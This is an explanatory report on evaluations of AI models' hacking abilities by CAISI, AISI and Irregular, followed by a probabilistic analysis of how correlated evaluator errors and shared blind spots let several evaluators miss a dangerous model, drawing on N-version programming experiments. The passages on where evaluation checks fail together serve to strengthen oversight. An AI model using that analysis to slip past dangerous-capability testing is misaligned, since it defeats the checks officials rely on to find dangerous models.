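The institutes also share software. CAISI rebuilt ExploitBench in AISI's Inspect framework, and in April it had tested V4 Pro with the simple agent that comes with Inspect. AISI also uses a simple agent for its narrow tasks. An agent that suits one model better than another could therefore bias both institutes' results in the same direction, though it isn't obvious which. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. But *PolyWorkBench* found that the choice of harness greatly affected the performance of Claude Opus 4.8 and hardly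 affected that of GLM-5.1, GLM-5.2's predecessor. If the same is true of hacking, a simple agent would reduce Claude's performance more, and both institutes would have overrated GLM-5.2 by comparison.

The two teams were also in close contact. They published a joint assessment of Kimi K3 later in July, so either may have known about the other's findings on GLM-5.2. People tend to look harder for mistakes in a surprising result than in one that matches a colleague's.

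AISI got a different result on its simulated network. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps and then stalled, finishing about as far along as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI treats this result as weaker evidence than those from its narrow tasks because it has only a few such networks. It also can't tell from the runs whether a model stalled because it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or because it couldn't keep a long plan going. The second problem would not show up in short tasks, however many evaluators ran them.

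Outside hacking, GLM-5.2 looked weaker. Z.ai had placed the model's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and reported no hacking results. CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, but found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. Overall, CAISI put it level with GPT-5.2, which was six months old. That gap was two months shorter than V4 Pro's, but the difference may reflect a change in tests. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 leave out the abstract-reasoning test, which had been one of V4 Pro's weakest results, and include ExploitBench, which CAISI had not used in April.

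### Kimi K3

The two institutes published a single verdict on Kimi K3 on July 23, a week after Moonshot released the model and shortly before its parameters were due to become public. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, while the top US models averaged 76%. K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious outcome, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The best models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. On The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best US models and 11 for GLM-5.2. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten runs.

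By working together, the institutes were able to combine an American exploit test with a British network within a week and give officials in both countries one statement to act on. But the joint verdict counts as one opinion, because nobody can tell whether the institutes would have agreed working separately. It also rests on few tests, because K3's hosting arrangements limited what the institutes could run. NIST notes that the estimate of K3's overall hacking ability comes from ExploitBench alone.

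GLM-5.2's score on ExploitBench also changed, from 21.4% (with a margin of 0.9 points) in CAISI's July report to 24% in the joint assessment. If the second figure is as precise as the first, the difference is about twice what chance would typically produce. It could still be due to chance, or someone could have changed a setting. K3's lead over GLM-5.2 is about 8 points with the later figure and 11 with the earlier one.

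Irregular separately ran K3 on three of its own test suites. Atomic Tasks tests individual technical skills, CyScenarioBench tests attacks with many stages, and FrontierCyber tests whether models can find weaknesses in real systems. K3 did well on Atomic Tasks. It was the first open-weight model that Irregular had seen solve a CyScenarioBench challenge, but it solved nothing on FrontierCyber. GLM-5.2 had solved nothing on either of the harder suites.

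These results, from a different set of tasks, supported the institutes' ranking of K3 above GLM-5.2 and below the best closed models. Irregular also reported two findings that the joint assessment lacked. It concluded that K3 trailed the best closed models more in reliability over long attacks than in security knowledge, the distinction that AISI could not make for GLM-5.2. It also found that K3 had reached a milestone on CyScenarioBench that closed models had first reached only in early 2026. The joint assessment showed that K3 was far behind, but not how quickly open-weight models were catching up on long attacks.

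The two sets of tests seem to conflict on browser exploitation. Irregular lists it among the challenges that K3 solved, but K3 never gained full control in the institutes' 41 tasks on Chrome's V8. The most likely explanation is that the tasks differed in difficulty. Irregular describes K3 as good at adapting publicly known attack techniques, and those may not have been enough to exploit recent V8 flaws. The different results give evaluators a reason to investigate the limits of K3's browser skills, which they would not have had if K3 had passed or failed both sets.

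Irregular's article is hard to use for anything more precise, because it gives no success rates or token budgets for K3. A "verified solve" could mean one success in two attempts or one in fifty. Irregular could have published those numbers without sharing any of its tasks or methods.

AISI had planned to run its usual tests on K3 once the parameters were public. In December 2026, NIST's news list included a later item on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August, but no full assessment of K3. By then Moonshot had released a successor. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the company cut hacking data before it released the new model's parameters. The July results come from K3, so they can't show how well the new model hacks.

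### Two doubling times

Evaluators can also compare how fast models are improving. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of the hacking tasks that the best models could complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. METR's results for software tasks give a doubling time of 4.2 months at the same success rate over about the same period. Those rates multiply task length by roughly 5.9 and 7.2 a year, respectively.

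The two estimates used different tasks and different human experts, which makes their similarity informative. But AISI calculated both, using METR's results for the second, and chose the starting point and which models to leave out. Including Claude Mythos Preview changes the estimate from METR's results from 4.2 months to 4.0. The lists of models also differ slightly, partly because METR lacks the capacity to test every release. None of this matters much for the comparison, since leaving out any single model moves AISI's own estimate to between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

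In November 2025, AISI estimated a doubling time of 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate had fallen by more than 3 months and differed from METR's by half a month. An official who compared one institute's November estimate with another's February estimate would see a large disagreement, mostly because the estimates were made at different times.

Evaluators can also agree on a rate more easily than on a level. If the time horizon doubles every d months, then after t months it is

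h(t) = h₀ · 2^(t/d)

Suppose one evaluator's setup is so weak that it halves every horizon. That evaluator measures ½h₀ · 2^(t/d), which has the same doubling time. Two evaluators could therefore agree exactly on the pace of progress while one thought current models could handle one hour of work and the other thought two. The estimated doubling time is wrong only if the fraction lost changes over time, as it does when a token cap holds newer models back more than older ones.

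AISI and METR also both have too few long tasks. AISI's suite has only six tasks of eight hours or more, the longest of them 12 hours, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. If progress sped up further, both evaluators could lose the ability to measure it at about the same time, and their continued agreement would then mean little.

### Tracing a disagreement to its stage

When two verdicts conflict, evaluators can usually find the cause without repeating the whole evaluation. It takes the least effort to check the model first and then work backward from the verdict, because evaluators can redo the later stages with results they already have.

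1. Check that both evaluators tested the same model. Even an open-weight model can come in different forms. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 in a compressed version because Z.ai seemed to serve that version to its own users. Closed models can change without a new name: AISI's first complete run of its second network, Cooling Tower, came from a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview. Safeguards matter as well, since a refusal can look like a failure. V4 Pro refused some of AISI's tasks until the testers tried again.

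2. Apply one threshold, or one definition of lag, to both sets of scores. If the verdicts now match, the evaluators agreed about the model and disagreed about where to draw the line.

3. Exchange the records of the runs and score them by each other's rules. This shows whether the evaluators treated cheating, crashes or partial success differently.

4. Compare results on tasks that both evaluators ran. If they agree on those and disagree elsewhere, the choice of tasks is responsible, and the next thing to discuss is whether they had the same threat model. Evaluators with no tasks in common can each run a public benchmark for this purpose, as CAISI did with GPQA Diamond.

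5. If they disagree on the shared tasks, repeat some runs with nothing changed, to see how much the scores vary by chance. Then change one setting at a time. Small settings can matter: CAISI found that GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5 to 10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommended.

6. If the scores, tasks and threshold all match and the verdicts still differ, the evaluators are weighing the same evidence differently. More testing may not help until each has explained which result would change its mind.

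Two causes often act together, and then the order of the checks affects the answer. Suppose that evaluator A gets 60% with its own tasks and a large budget, and evaluator B gets 30% with other tasks and a small budget. They run the two missing combinations and get these hypothetical scores:

| | Large budget | Small budget |
|---|---|---|
| A's tasks | 60% | 35% |
| B's tasks | 50% | 30% |

If we start from A's result and change the budget first, the budget accounts for 25 points and the tasks for 5. If we change the tasks first, the budget accounts for 20 points and the tasks for 10. A fair summary is the average over both orders, which is 22.5 points for the budget and 7.5 for the tasks. If the evaluators had run only one of the two missing combinations, they could not have noticed that the budget and the tasks interact.

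When two evaluators' results disagree, they can check whether budget or harness explains the difference without revealing private tasks. Each can run its own tasks with the other's budget and harness, as long as both have published those settings in enough detail. They can do this at any time with an open-weight model, but with a closed model they need the developer to allow more runs, and their access may have ended by the time they compare results.

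## How shared errors reduce the value of a second opinion

Evaluators can usually trace a disagreement to its cause, but when they agree, there is no discrepancy to investigate. The value of a second or third matching verdict depends on how likely the evaluators are to be wrong together, and a simple probability calculation shows that even a modest overlap in their errors removes most of that value.

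### The error of an average

Suppose that n evaluators each estimate what share of a set of tasks a model can complete, and an official averages their estimates. Let s be the standard deviation of each evaluator's error, which is roughly the error's typical size. Let r be the correlation between any two evaluators' errors, from 0 (the errors are unrelated) to 1 (the errors always match). The correlation between their estimates can be much higher than r, because two excellent evaluators will both give high estimates for strong models and low estimates for weak ones, even if their small errors are unrelated.

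The variance of the average (the square of its standard deviation) is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by n². There are n variances, each equal to s², and n(n−1) covariances, each equal to rs². Therefore

variance of the average = s²(1 + (n−1)r)/n = rs² + (1−r)s²/n

Adding evaluators shrinks the second term on the right but not the first, so the variance never falls below rs². If each evaluator's typical error is 10 percentage points, the average of four independent evaluators has a typical error of 5 points. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average of four has a typical error of 7.9 points, and the average of a thousand still has one of 7.1.

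The same formula gives the effective number of evaluators, meaning how many independent ones would produce an equally accurate average. Independent evaluators have a variance of s² divided by their number, so

effective number = n/(1 + (n−1)r)

As the number of sources n grows, their effective number approaches a ceiling of 1/r, where r is the average correlation between their errors. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) proved a general version for sources with normally distributed errors, showing that a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured an average correlation of 0.391 among nine language models that judged the same questions, which makes their effective number 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. Adding more similar models could not raise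 it above about 2.6.

| Correlation of errors | 2 evaluators | 3 evaluators | 5 evaluators | 9 evaluators | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 9 | none |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 5.0 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

Two evaluators whose errors correlate at 0.1 are worth about as much as nine whose errors correlate at 0.5. An official with money for more testing may therefore do better to pay for one evaluator who works differently than for several who work alike.

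All of this assumes that errors are as likely to be too high as too low. If every evaluator's result is off by the same amount b, the expected squared error of the average is b² plus the variance above. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, split the error of a panel of language models this way, and only the variance term shrinks as the panel grows. Suppose a small token budget lowers every evaluator's result by 20 points, and each evaluator also has an independent error of about 10 points. One evaluator will typically be off by 22.4 points, and the average of a hundred by 20.0.

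The correlation between evaluators' errors, r, doesn't reveal a constant bias that they share. If two evaluators score every model 20 points too low and their remaining errors are unrelated, r is 0 and their effective number is 2, but comparing their results would never expose the bias. If someone honestly gets a higher score with a larger budget, the official should use that score instead of averaging it with the others.

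### Missing a danger together

Officials often care less about an average score than about whether any evaluator will notice a dangerous model. The chance that at least one will notice depends heavily on whether the evaluators' errors are independent. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives the example of ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, and one time in ten if their failures always coincide.

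If five evaluators each miss a dangerous model 20% of the time, and their misses are independent, the probability that all five miss it is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%.

Suppose instead that they share a blind spot that accounts for half of each one's misses. It might be a route to harm that none of them thought of. Let γ be the chance that the blind spot hides a dangerous model from everyone, and let q be the chance that an evaluator misses the model for its own reasons when the blind spot isn't involved. Each evaluator's total miss rate is then

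p = γ + (1−γ)q

Half of 20% is 10%, so γ = 0.1. Solving 0.2 = 0.1 + 0.9q gives q = 0.111. The chance that all n evaluators miss the model is

γ + (1−γ)qⁿ

For five evaluators this is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.111⁵, or 10.0%, about 300 times the figure for independent evaluators.

| Evaluators | All miss, independent errors | All miss, half of misses shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% |
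| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 10.0% |

The second evaluator still helps a good deal, but the third, fourth and fifth add almost nothing.

The model comes from reliability engineering, where the shared fraction of failures (here one half) is called the "beta factor". According to Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, K. N. Fleming introduced it in 1975. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) applies it to audits of AI agents.

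A beta factor of one half may be too high or too low for AI evaluators. An engineering checklist that Rausand and Lundteigen describe assigns 30% to the worst-designed equipment. Ghanem and Al-Bander assume, but did not measure, a beta factor of 90% for an AI auditor built on the same family of models as the agent it audits. With a beta factor of 30%, all five evaluators would miss the danger 6% of the time. Even with 10%, they would all miss it 2% of the time, more than 60 times the rate if their errors were independent.

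Adding one evaluator without the blind spot therefore helps more than adding any number who have it. Replacing one of the five with an outsider whose misses are unrelated to the others' cuts the chance that everyone misses the danger from 10% to 2%. Even an outsider who misses 40% of dangerous models, twice as many as each of the others, would lower that chance to 4%.

The model is crude in two ways that bias its results in opposite directions. First, it assumes that a shared cause always affects the whole group. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025) describes this simplification and notes that the commission's own models instead allow for causes that disable only some components. A bug in one testing framework, for example, would affect only the evaluators who use it, so the model exaggerates the danger when evaluators share only some of their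 tools.

But the model also assumes that evaluators who share nothing are independent, as Ghanem and Al-Bander point out. Some dangerous AI models may be hard for anyone to catch. Suppose that each of five evaluators misses 5% of the easy half of dangerous models and 35% of the hard half, with no other connection between their errors. Each still misses 20% overall, but all five miss the danger 0.26% of the time, about eight times as often as they would if their errors were independent. Separate methods can remove this overlap only if the models that are hard to catch differ from one method to another.

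The effective number from the previous calculation also understates the risk here. With half of the misses shared, the correlation between two evaluators' misses is 0.44, so five evaluators have an effective number of 1.8. But 1.8 independent evaluators would all miss the danger only 5.5% of the time, while these five would all miss it 10% of the time. To match 10%, the effective number would have to be about 1.4. The same group can have different effective numbers for different purposes, as Li and colleagues found with their panel of 32 language models. The panel was worth about two independent votes when they counted wrong answers, and between 2.3 and 3.8 human judges when they measured how closely its answers matched the full range of human opinion.

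### How far an all-clear should lower concern

The calculations so far assume that a model is dangerous and estimate the chance that evaluators will notice. An official instead knows the evaluators' verdicts and must judge whether the model is dangerous. Suppose the official initially gives a 10% chance that it is, and that each evaluator flags 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones.

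A dangerous model therefore gets an all-clear 20% of the time and a safe one 90% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the chance of danger after one all-clear is

(0.1 × 0.2)/(0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.9) = 0.02/0.83 = 2.4%

Several verdicts are easier to follow as odds. The initial odds of danger are 1 to 9, and each independent all-clear multiplies them by 0.2/0.9, or 2/9. After three, the odds are about 1 to 820, a 0.12% chance of danger.

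If the three evaluators used identical methods and always made identical errors, the second and third all-clears were certain once the first came in, so they leave the chance of danger at 2.4%. The official would see the same three reports if the evaluators' errors were independent, but the remaining risk is 20 times as high when the errors are shared.

Evaluators' errors can also be partly shared. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a shared method has a flaw that gives every model an all-clear, safe or dangerous, whoever runs the test. If the method works, evaluators err independently. To keep the overall error rates the same, a working test must miss one in nine dangerous models and wrongly flag one in nine safe ones. The chance that a model is dangerous after n unanimous all-clears is then as follows:

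| Unanimous all-clears | Independent evaluators | Method with a 10% chance of a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| 2 | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| 3 | 0.12% | 1.5% |
| 10 | practically zero | 2.9% |
| 20 | practically zero | 5.7% |

Ten all-clears are less reassuring than one because working tests produce some false alarms. Ten working tests would all clear a safe model only about 31% of the time, so a longer run of all-clears makes it more likely that the method is broken and would have cleared any model. With enough all-clears, the official's estimate returns to its original 10%, because a broken method provides no information about the model.

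Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues calculated this effect in *Too good to be true* (2016) for witnesses who pick a suspect from a police line-up. They assumed an even chance of guilt beforehand and took witnesses' error rates from experiments with simulated crimes. If 1% of line-ups are so badly run that nearly every witness picks the suspect, guilty or not, no number of unanimous witnesses can make guilt 95% certain. Even if only one line-up in ten thousand is that bad, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three.

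How much officials should distrust agreement between evaluators depends on how often working tests disagree by chance. Working tests with very few false alarms would produce long runs of all-clears for safe models. Evaluators can also check for a flaw that stops a test from ever raising an alarm, by running the test on a model they already know has the dangerous ability. If the test flags that model, such a flaw is much less likely. A subtler flaw, such as tasks that miss one kind of attack, could still go undetected.

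### Why disagreement helps an average, and when it doesn't

If shared errors are the problem, it is tempting to think that the more evaluators disagree, the better. A well-known result about averages seems to support this. Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, used it to study groups of neural networks, but it holds for any set of numerical estimates:

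squared error of the average = mean squared error of the individuals − spread

The spread is the mean squared difference between the individual estimates and their average. The equation follows from splitting each evaluator's error into two parts: the estimate minus the average, and the average minus the truth. When we square the sum of these parts and take the mean over all evaluators, the cross terms cancel because differences from an average sum to zero. This leaves the spread plus the squared error of the average.

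Suppose that three evaluators estimate a model's time horizon at 4, 5 and 8 hours, and that the true figure is 6.

- The individual errors are −2, −1 and 2 hours. Their squares are 4, 1 and 4, with a mean of 3.
- The average estimate is 5.67 hours. The squared distances from it are 2.78, 0.44 and 5.44, with a mean of 2.89.
- The squared error of the average is 3 − 2.89, or 0.11. As a check, 5.67 is 0.33 hours from the truth, and 0.33² is 0.11.

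The average is off by 20 minutes, although each evaluator is off by at least an hour. Two evaluators guessed too low and one too high, so their errors partly cancel. The spread can't be negative, so the squared error of the average is never greater than the mean squared error of the individuals.

But a worse evaluator also adds spread. If the third evaluator had reported 14 hours instead of 8, the spread would have risen from 2.89 to 20.2. The mean individual squared error would have risen more, from 3 to 23, and the average would have been off by 1.67 hours instead of 0.33. Extra spread improves the average only if the mean individual squared error rises by less than the spread does. The average can also be accurate without any spread, as it would be if all three evaluators had correctly answered 6 hours.

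An official can calculate the spread without knowing the truth, and the mean individual squared error must be at least as large as the spread. From the estimates of 4, 5 and 8 alone, the official can tell that a typical evaluator is off by at least 1.7 hours (the square root of the spread, 2.89). However, as Krogh and Vedelsby note, low disagreement doesn't imply low error.

This form of the equation also applies only to squared errors and a plain or weighted average, as Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023) stress in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*. They found related equations for some other measures of error, but for yes-or-no verdicts the effect of disagreement depends on what the right answers are. For example, three evaluators might give verdicts on three models and go with the majority. If each evaluator is wrong about only one model, and it's a different model each time,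 the majority is right about all three. If each is instead right about only one, again a different model each time, the majority is wrong about all three, even though the vote on every model is two to one in both cases.

Increasing diversity by other measures doesn't guarantee an improvement either. Li and colleagues constructed panels of four equally accurate judges. One panel was 14% more diverse than another by a common statistical measure, yet its squared error was 25% higher. Wood and colleagues conclude that designers should balance diversity against individual accuracy instead of maximizing diversity.

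Sometimes the official should ignore the weaker of two evaluators. Suppose one evaluator's typical error is 10 points and the other's is 20. If their errors are independent, a plain average has a typical error of 11.2 points, which is worse than using the first evaluator alone. Giving the first evaluator 80% of the weight reduces the error to 8.9 points. But if the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the best weight for the weaker evaluator is zero. Kohli's panel may have had a similar problem, since its best member roughly matched or beat the majority vote. In practice, it is hard to know beforehand which evaluator is better.

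### The break-even point for harmonization

Harmonization can make each evaluator more accurate, and it can also make their errors more alike. Let s₁ and r₁ be the typical error and the correlation when evaluators use separate methods, and s₂ and r₂ the same quantities after they harmonize. Leaving aside any common bias, harmonization makes the average more accurate if

s₂²(1 + (n−1)r₂)/n < s₁²(1 + (n−1)r₁)/n

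which rearranges to

s₂²/s₁² < (1 + (n−1)r₁)/(1 + (n−1)r₂)

The right-hand side is the effective number of evaluators after harmonization divided by the effective number before it. So harmonization is worthwhile if it reduces each evaluator's error variance by a larger percentage than it reduces the effective number of evaluators.

Suppose three evaluators have typical errors of 20 points and a correlation of 0.2, partly because each chooses its own token budget. They then agree on a minimum budget, which lowers their typical error to 15 points and raises the correlation to 0.5. Because each evaluator's variance falls by 44% while the effective number of independent evaluators falls by only 30%, from 2.1 to 1.5, the typical error of their average falls from 13.7 points to 12.2.

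Suppose instead that the same three evaluators adopt a single set of tasks. Each evaluator's typical error falls only to 18 points, because the shared tasks have flaws too, and the correlation between their errors rises to 0.7. The variance of each evaluator's error falls by 19%, but the effective number of evaluators falls by 42%, so the typical error of their average rises from 13.7 points to 16.1 even though each evaluator has become more accurate.

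A rise in correlation isn't always a bad sign, however. Split each evaluator's variance into a shared part, c² = rs², and a private part, u² = (1−r)s². If harmonization removes only private errors, r goes up because the shared part is now a larger fraction of what remains, yet nobody has acquired a new error. In these terms, harmonization improves the average if

c₂² − c₁² < (u₁² − u₂²)/n

When n evaluators average their results, the variance from private errors is divided by n, but the variance from shared errors remains in full. In the token-budget example, harmonization raises the shared variance by 32.5 and lowers the private variance by 207.5. It therefore helps a group of up to six evaluators and harms a larger one, because 207.5/n is less than 32.5 when n is seven or more.

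Research on forecasting groups supports the same conclusion. *Optimal Forecasting Groups* finds that the most accurate type of forecaster should be in the majority in a small group, while the type whose members' errors overlap least should dominate in a large one. For large groups, *The Composition of Optimally Wise Crowds* finds a linear tradeoff between diversity and accuracy. Only a handful of organizations test any one AI model for a given danger, so accuracy matters more than discussions of the wisdom of crowds usually suggest.

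The balance shifts if the aim is to catch every dangerous model. With several evaluators, the chance that all of them miss a danger is close to the individual miss rate times the fraction of misses that are shared, called the beta factor. Suppose five evaluators with separate methods each miss 30% of dangerous models, and a fifth of those misses are shared. All five will miss a danger about 6% of the time. If harmonizing their methods halves the individual miss rate to 15% but makes 60% of misses shared, all five will miss it 9% of the time. To lower the chance that all five miss a danger, harmonization would have to keep the shared fraction below about 40%. An official who reads only one evaluator's report would still prefer harmonized methods, because that evaluator would miss half as many dangers.

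Common bias can outweigh all of these considerations. If evaluators with separate methods all use budgets that are too small, they share a bias that varying their tasks will not average away. A minimum budget that reduced this bias from 20 points to 5 would cut the squared error by 375, which is more than the 187 that random errors contribute to the average of the three evaluators with separate methods. A shared task set could instead increase the common bias by giving every evaluator a bias that only one had before.

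Rausand and Lundteigen distinguish between removing the root cause of failures, which reduces both private and shared failures, and reducing "coupling", such as identical software, procedures or staff, which reduces only shared ones. This distinction can help evaluators choose what to harmonize. A minimum token budget removes a root cause of low scores and adds little coupling if each evaluator keeps its own tasks and tools. Requiring everyone to use the same harness might remove the same cause, but any fault in that harness would then affect every result.

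## Where separate teams have made the same errors

The break-even calculations took the correlation between evaluators' errors as given. In the 1980s, when at least one airliner and a Swedish railway already relied on separately written programs, software engineers ran tests and found that teams that never coordinated still made related errors. Keeping evaluators' methods separate may therefore not be enough to get the benefits of independence.

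In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, the versions run side by side, and the system acts on the majority's output. If the versions fail independently, the majority will almost never be wrong.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports an experiment in which 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote an anti-missile program from the same specification. The program had to read simulated radar reflections, check 15 mostly geometric conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the project with one another, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and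 compared the output with that of a 28th "gold" program, which had already been through several million test cases.

The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and on average a program failed on about 700 of the million cases. At those rates, if the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same case about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, and in two cases eight programs failed at once.

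The common faults involved programs from both universities, so copying doesn't explain them. Some came from gaps in the students' understanding of mathematics. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which is mathematically correct but can give the wrong answer in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle they form is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson asked the students which parts had been hardest and got surprisingly similar answers.

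Knight and Leveson judged that none of the common faults came from the shared specification, whose ambiguities researchers had already found and fixed in an earlier experiment. The common errors arose in the work that the students did separately, so sharing less may not be enough to avoid shared errors.

### The critics and the reply

The main critics were Algirdas Avizienis, a pioneer of N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles, and his former students. About four years later, Knight and Leveson answered them point by point in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

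| Objection | Reply |
|---|---|
| The programmers were students on a class project | The critics' experiments used students too. One participant had over ten years of professional experience, and that program's failures still overlapped with those of a student who had none |
| The students followed no disciplined development method | The programs failed on 0.07% of cases on average, compared with 27% in one of the critics' own experiments (though its test cases may have been unusually hard) |
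| A screen of 200 tests was too weak | The students had tested their programs beforehand. More testing might not remove common faults, because people who write tests probably overlook the same things as people who write programs |
| The task was too small to allow much diversity | The short specification left the choice of algorithms open, while the critics' 64-page one prescribed many of them |
| A later experiment by the critics got different results | That experiment counted identical faults and did not test whether failures coincided more often than chance would predict |

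The last reply matters most, because the critics' evidence didn't address the question. A NASA-led group did test for independence, using 20 programs from four universities, and also rejected it. One of the critics was a member of that group.

The critics had admitted that part of their 64-page specification was too detailed and limited the diversity of the programs. A testing protocol that prescribes every step could likewise make the work of otherwise separate evaluators less diverse.

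Knight and Leveson also explain why common failures are hard to predict from the programs. Many of the faults that made programs fail together looked unrelated and were sometimes in different parts of the code. Two evaluators' methods could likewise look different on paper and still miss the same dangers, so somebody has to compare their results to find out.

Knight and Leveson concluded only that independence failed for this particular program, and did not claim that voting was useless. In their data, the majority vote of three programs failed on about 40 cases in a million on average, compared with 700 for a single program. If failures had been independent, it would have failed on only about one case in a million. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) also point out in *Modelling software design diversity* that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

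### Why isolated teams fail together

Eckhardt and Lee had already shown in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985) that even completely isolated teams shouldn't expect their failures to be independent, because some inputs are hard for everybody. The hard half of the dangerous models in the earlier example of five evaluators is like this.

Their argument carries over directly to evaluators. Let x be a dangerous model, and let θ(x) be the chance that a randomly chosen evaluator misses the danger. If two evaluators work in complete isolation, the chance that both miss this particular model is θ(x)². To get the chance that both miss a randomly chosen dangerous model, we average θ(x)² over all of them. The average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance, so

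chance that both miss = p² + variance of θ

where p is the average miss rate. Independence would give p² alone. The variance is zero only if every dangerous model is equally hard to catch, and otherwise the two evaluators miss dangers together more often than independence predicts.

Suppose that nine tenths of dangerous models are easy to catch and the rest are hard, and that each evaluator misses 10% of the easy ones and 90% of the hard ones. Each evaluator then misses 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 18%, of dangerous models overall. If two evaluators' errors were fully independent, both would miss 0.18², or 3.2%, of dangerous models. But both miss 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9², or 9%, when their errors are independent only within each group.

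The evaluators have not influenced each other, but when one misses a dangerous model, that model is more likely to be a hard case. Half of all misses come from the hard tenth of models. So if the first evaluator missed a dangerous model, the chance that the second missed it too is 50% rather than 18%.

Evaluators who each have a budget of 2.5 million tokens would all find it hard to assess a model whose only dangerous ability is carrying out attacks as long as the one in The Last Ones, even if they shared no staff or funding.

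### Methods with different hard cases

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended this theory to teams that deliberately use different methods. Now each method has its own hard cases. If methods A and B have miss rates θ_A(x) and θ_B(x) for model x, then

chance that both miss = p_A p_B + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

The covariance is positive if the same models tend to be hard for both methods, and negative if models that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. When it is negative, the pair does better than two methods that fail independently.

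If each method again misses 90% of its own hard tenth and 10% of everything else, but the two hard tenths don't overlap, 2.6% of dangerous models get past both evaluators. That compares with 3.2% if their errors are independent and 9% if they share the same hard tenth. The more the hard tenths overlap, the more dangerous models get past both.

| Share of A's hard cases that are also hard for B | Dangerous models that both miss |
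|---|---|
| None | 2.6% |
| 10% (what chance would produce) | 3.2% |
| 50% | 5.8% |
| All | 9.0% |

Littlewood and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify assuming a negative covariance in a real project. The covariance in Knight and Leveson's data was positive. It is more realistic to hope that the errors of different methods will overlap only partly, which would still be better than using one method twice.

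A second method can be useful even if it is much worse than the first. Suppose that A misses 18% of dangerous models and that B's hard tenth doesn't overlap with A's, but B also misses many ordinary cases. B could miss almost half of the ordinary cases, and about 52% of dangerous models overall, before the pair missed more than two evaluators who both used A.

That holds only if one evaluator's alarm is enough to trigger action, and it doesn't account for the false alarms that a poor method might also raise. Littlewood and colleagues note that if two out of three evaluators must agree, a group with different methods can do worse than one that uses a single method.

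According to the theory, it is also better to spread evaluators evenly across methods when one alarm is enough and the methods are about equally good. With five evaluators and three methods, for example, a 2-2-1 split is better than 3-1-1.

### Differences that don't help

Two recent experiments with AI programmers show that teams can work differently and still find the same cases hard. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment using AI instead of students. They used 69 combinations of coding tool, language model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the same screen of 200 tests. In a million cases, there were 429 in which two or more programs failed, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent.

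Most of the failures came from one mistake in geometry. The specification requires programs to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be larger than the smallest circle that contains them. This mistake is as easy to make in Rust as in Pascal.

Changing the coding tool did little to reduce shared errors either. Ron and colleagues compared pairs in which both programs failed at least once. Among pairs from the same tool, 65% failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 55% of pairs from different tools.

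Voting among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million. Much of the gain came from outvoting one very bad program, which accounted for more than half of all the failures by single programs. About a third of the possible groups of three still failed on some inputs, with an average of about 416 failures and a maximum of 419. Voting removed the errors that only one program made but had almost no effect on the main shared error.

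*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covers a broader setting, with 12 language models, 224 programming problems and five programming languages. Voting among five programs raised the share of problems solved without any error from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain the researchers calculated for independent failures. When all the programs in a group came from one model, voting achieved less than 30% of the calculated gain. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the style of the prompt.

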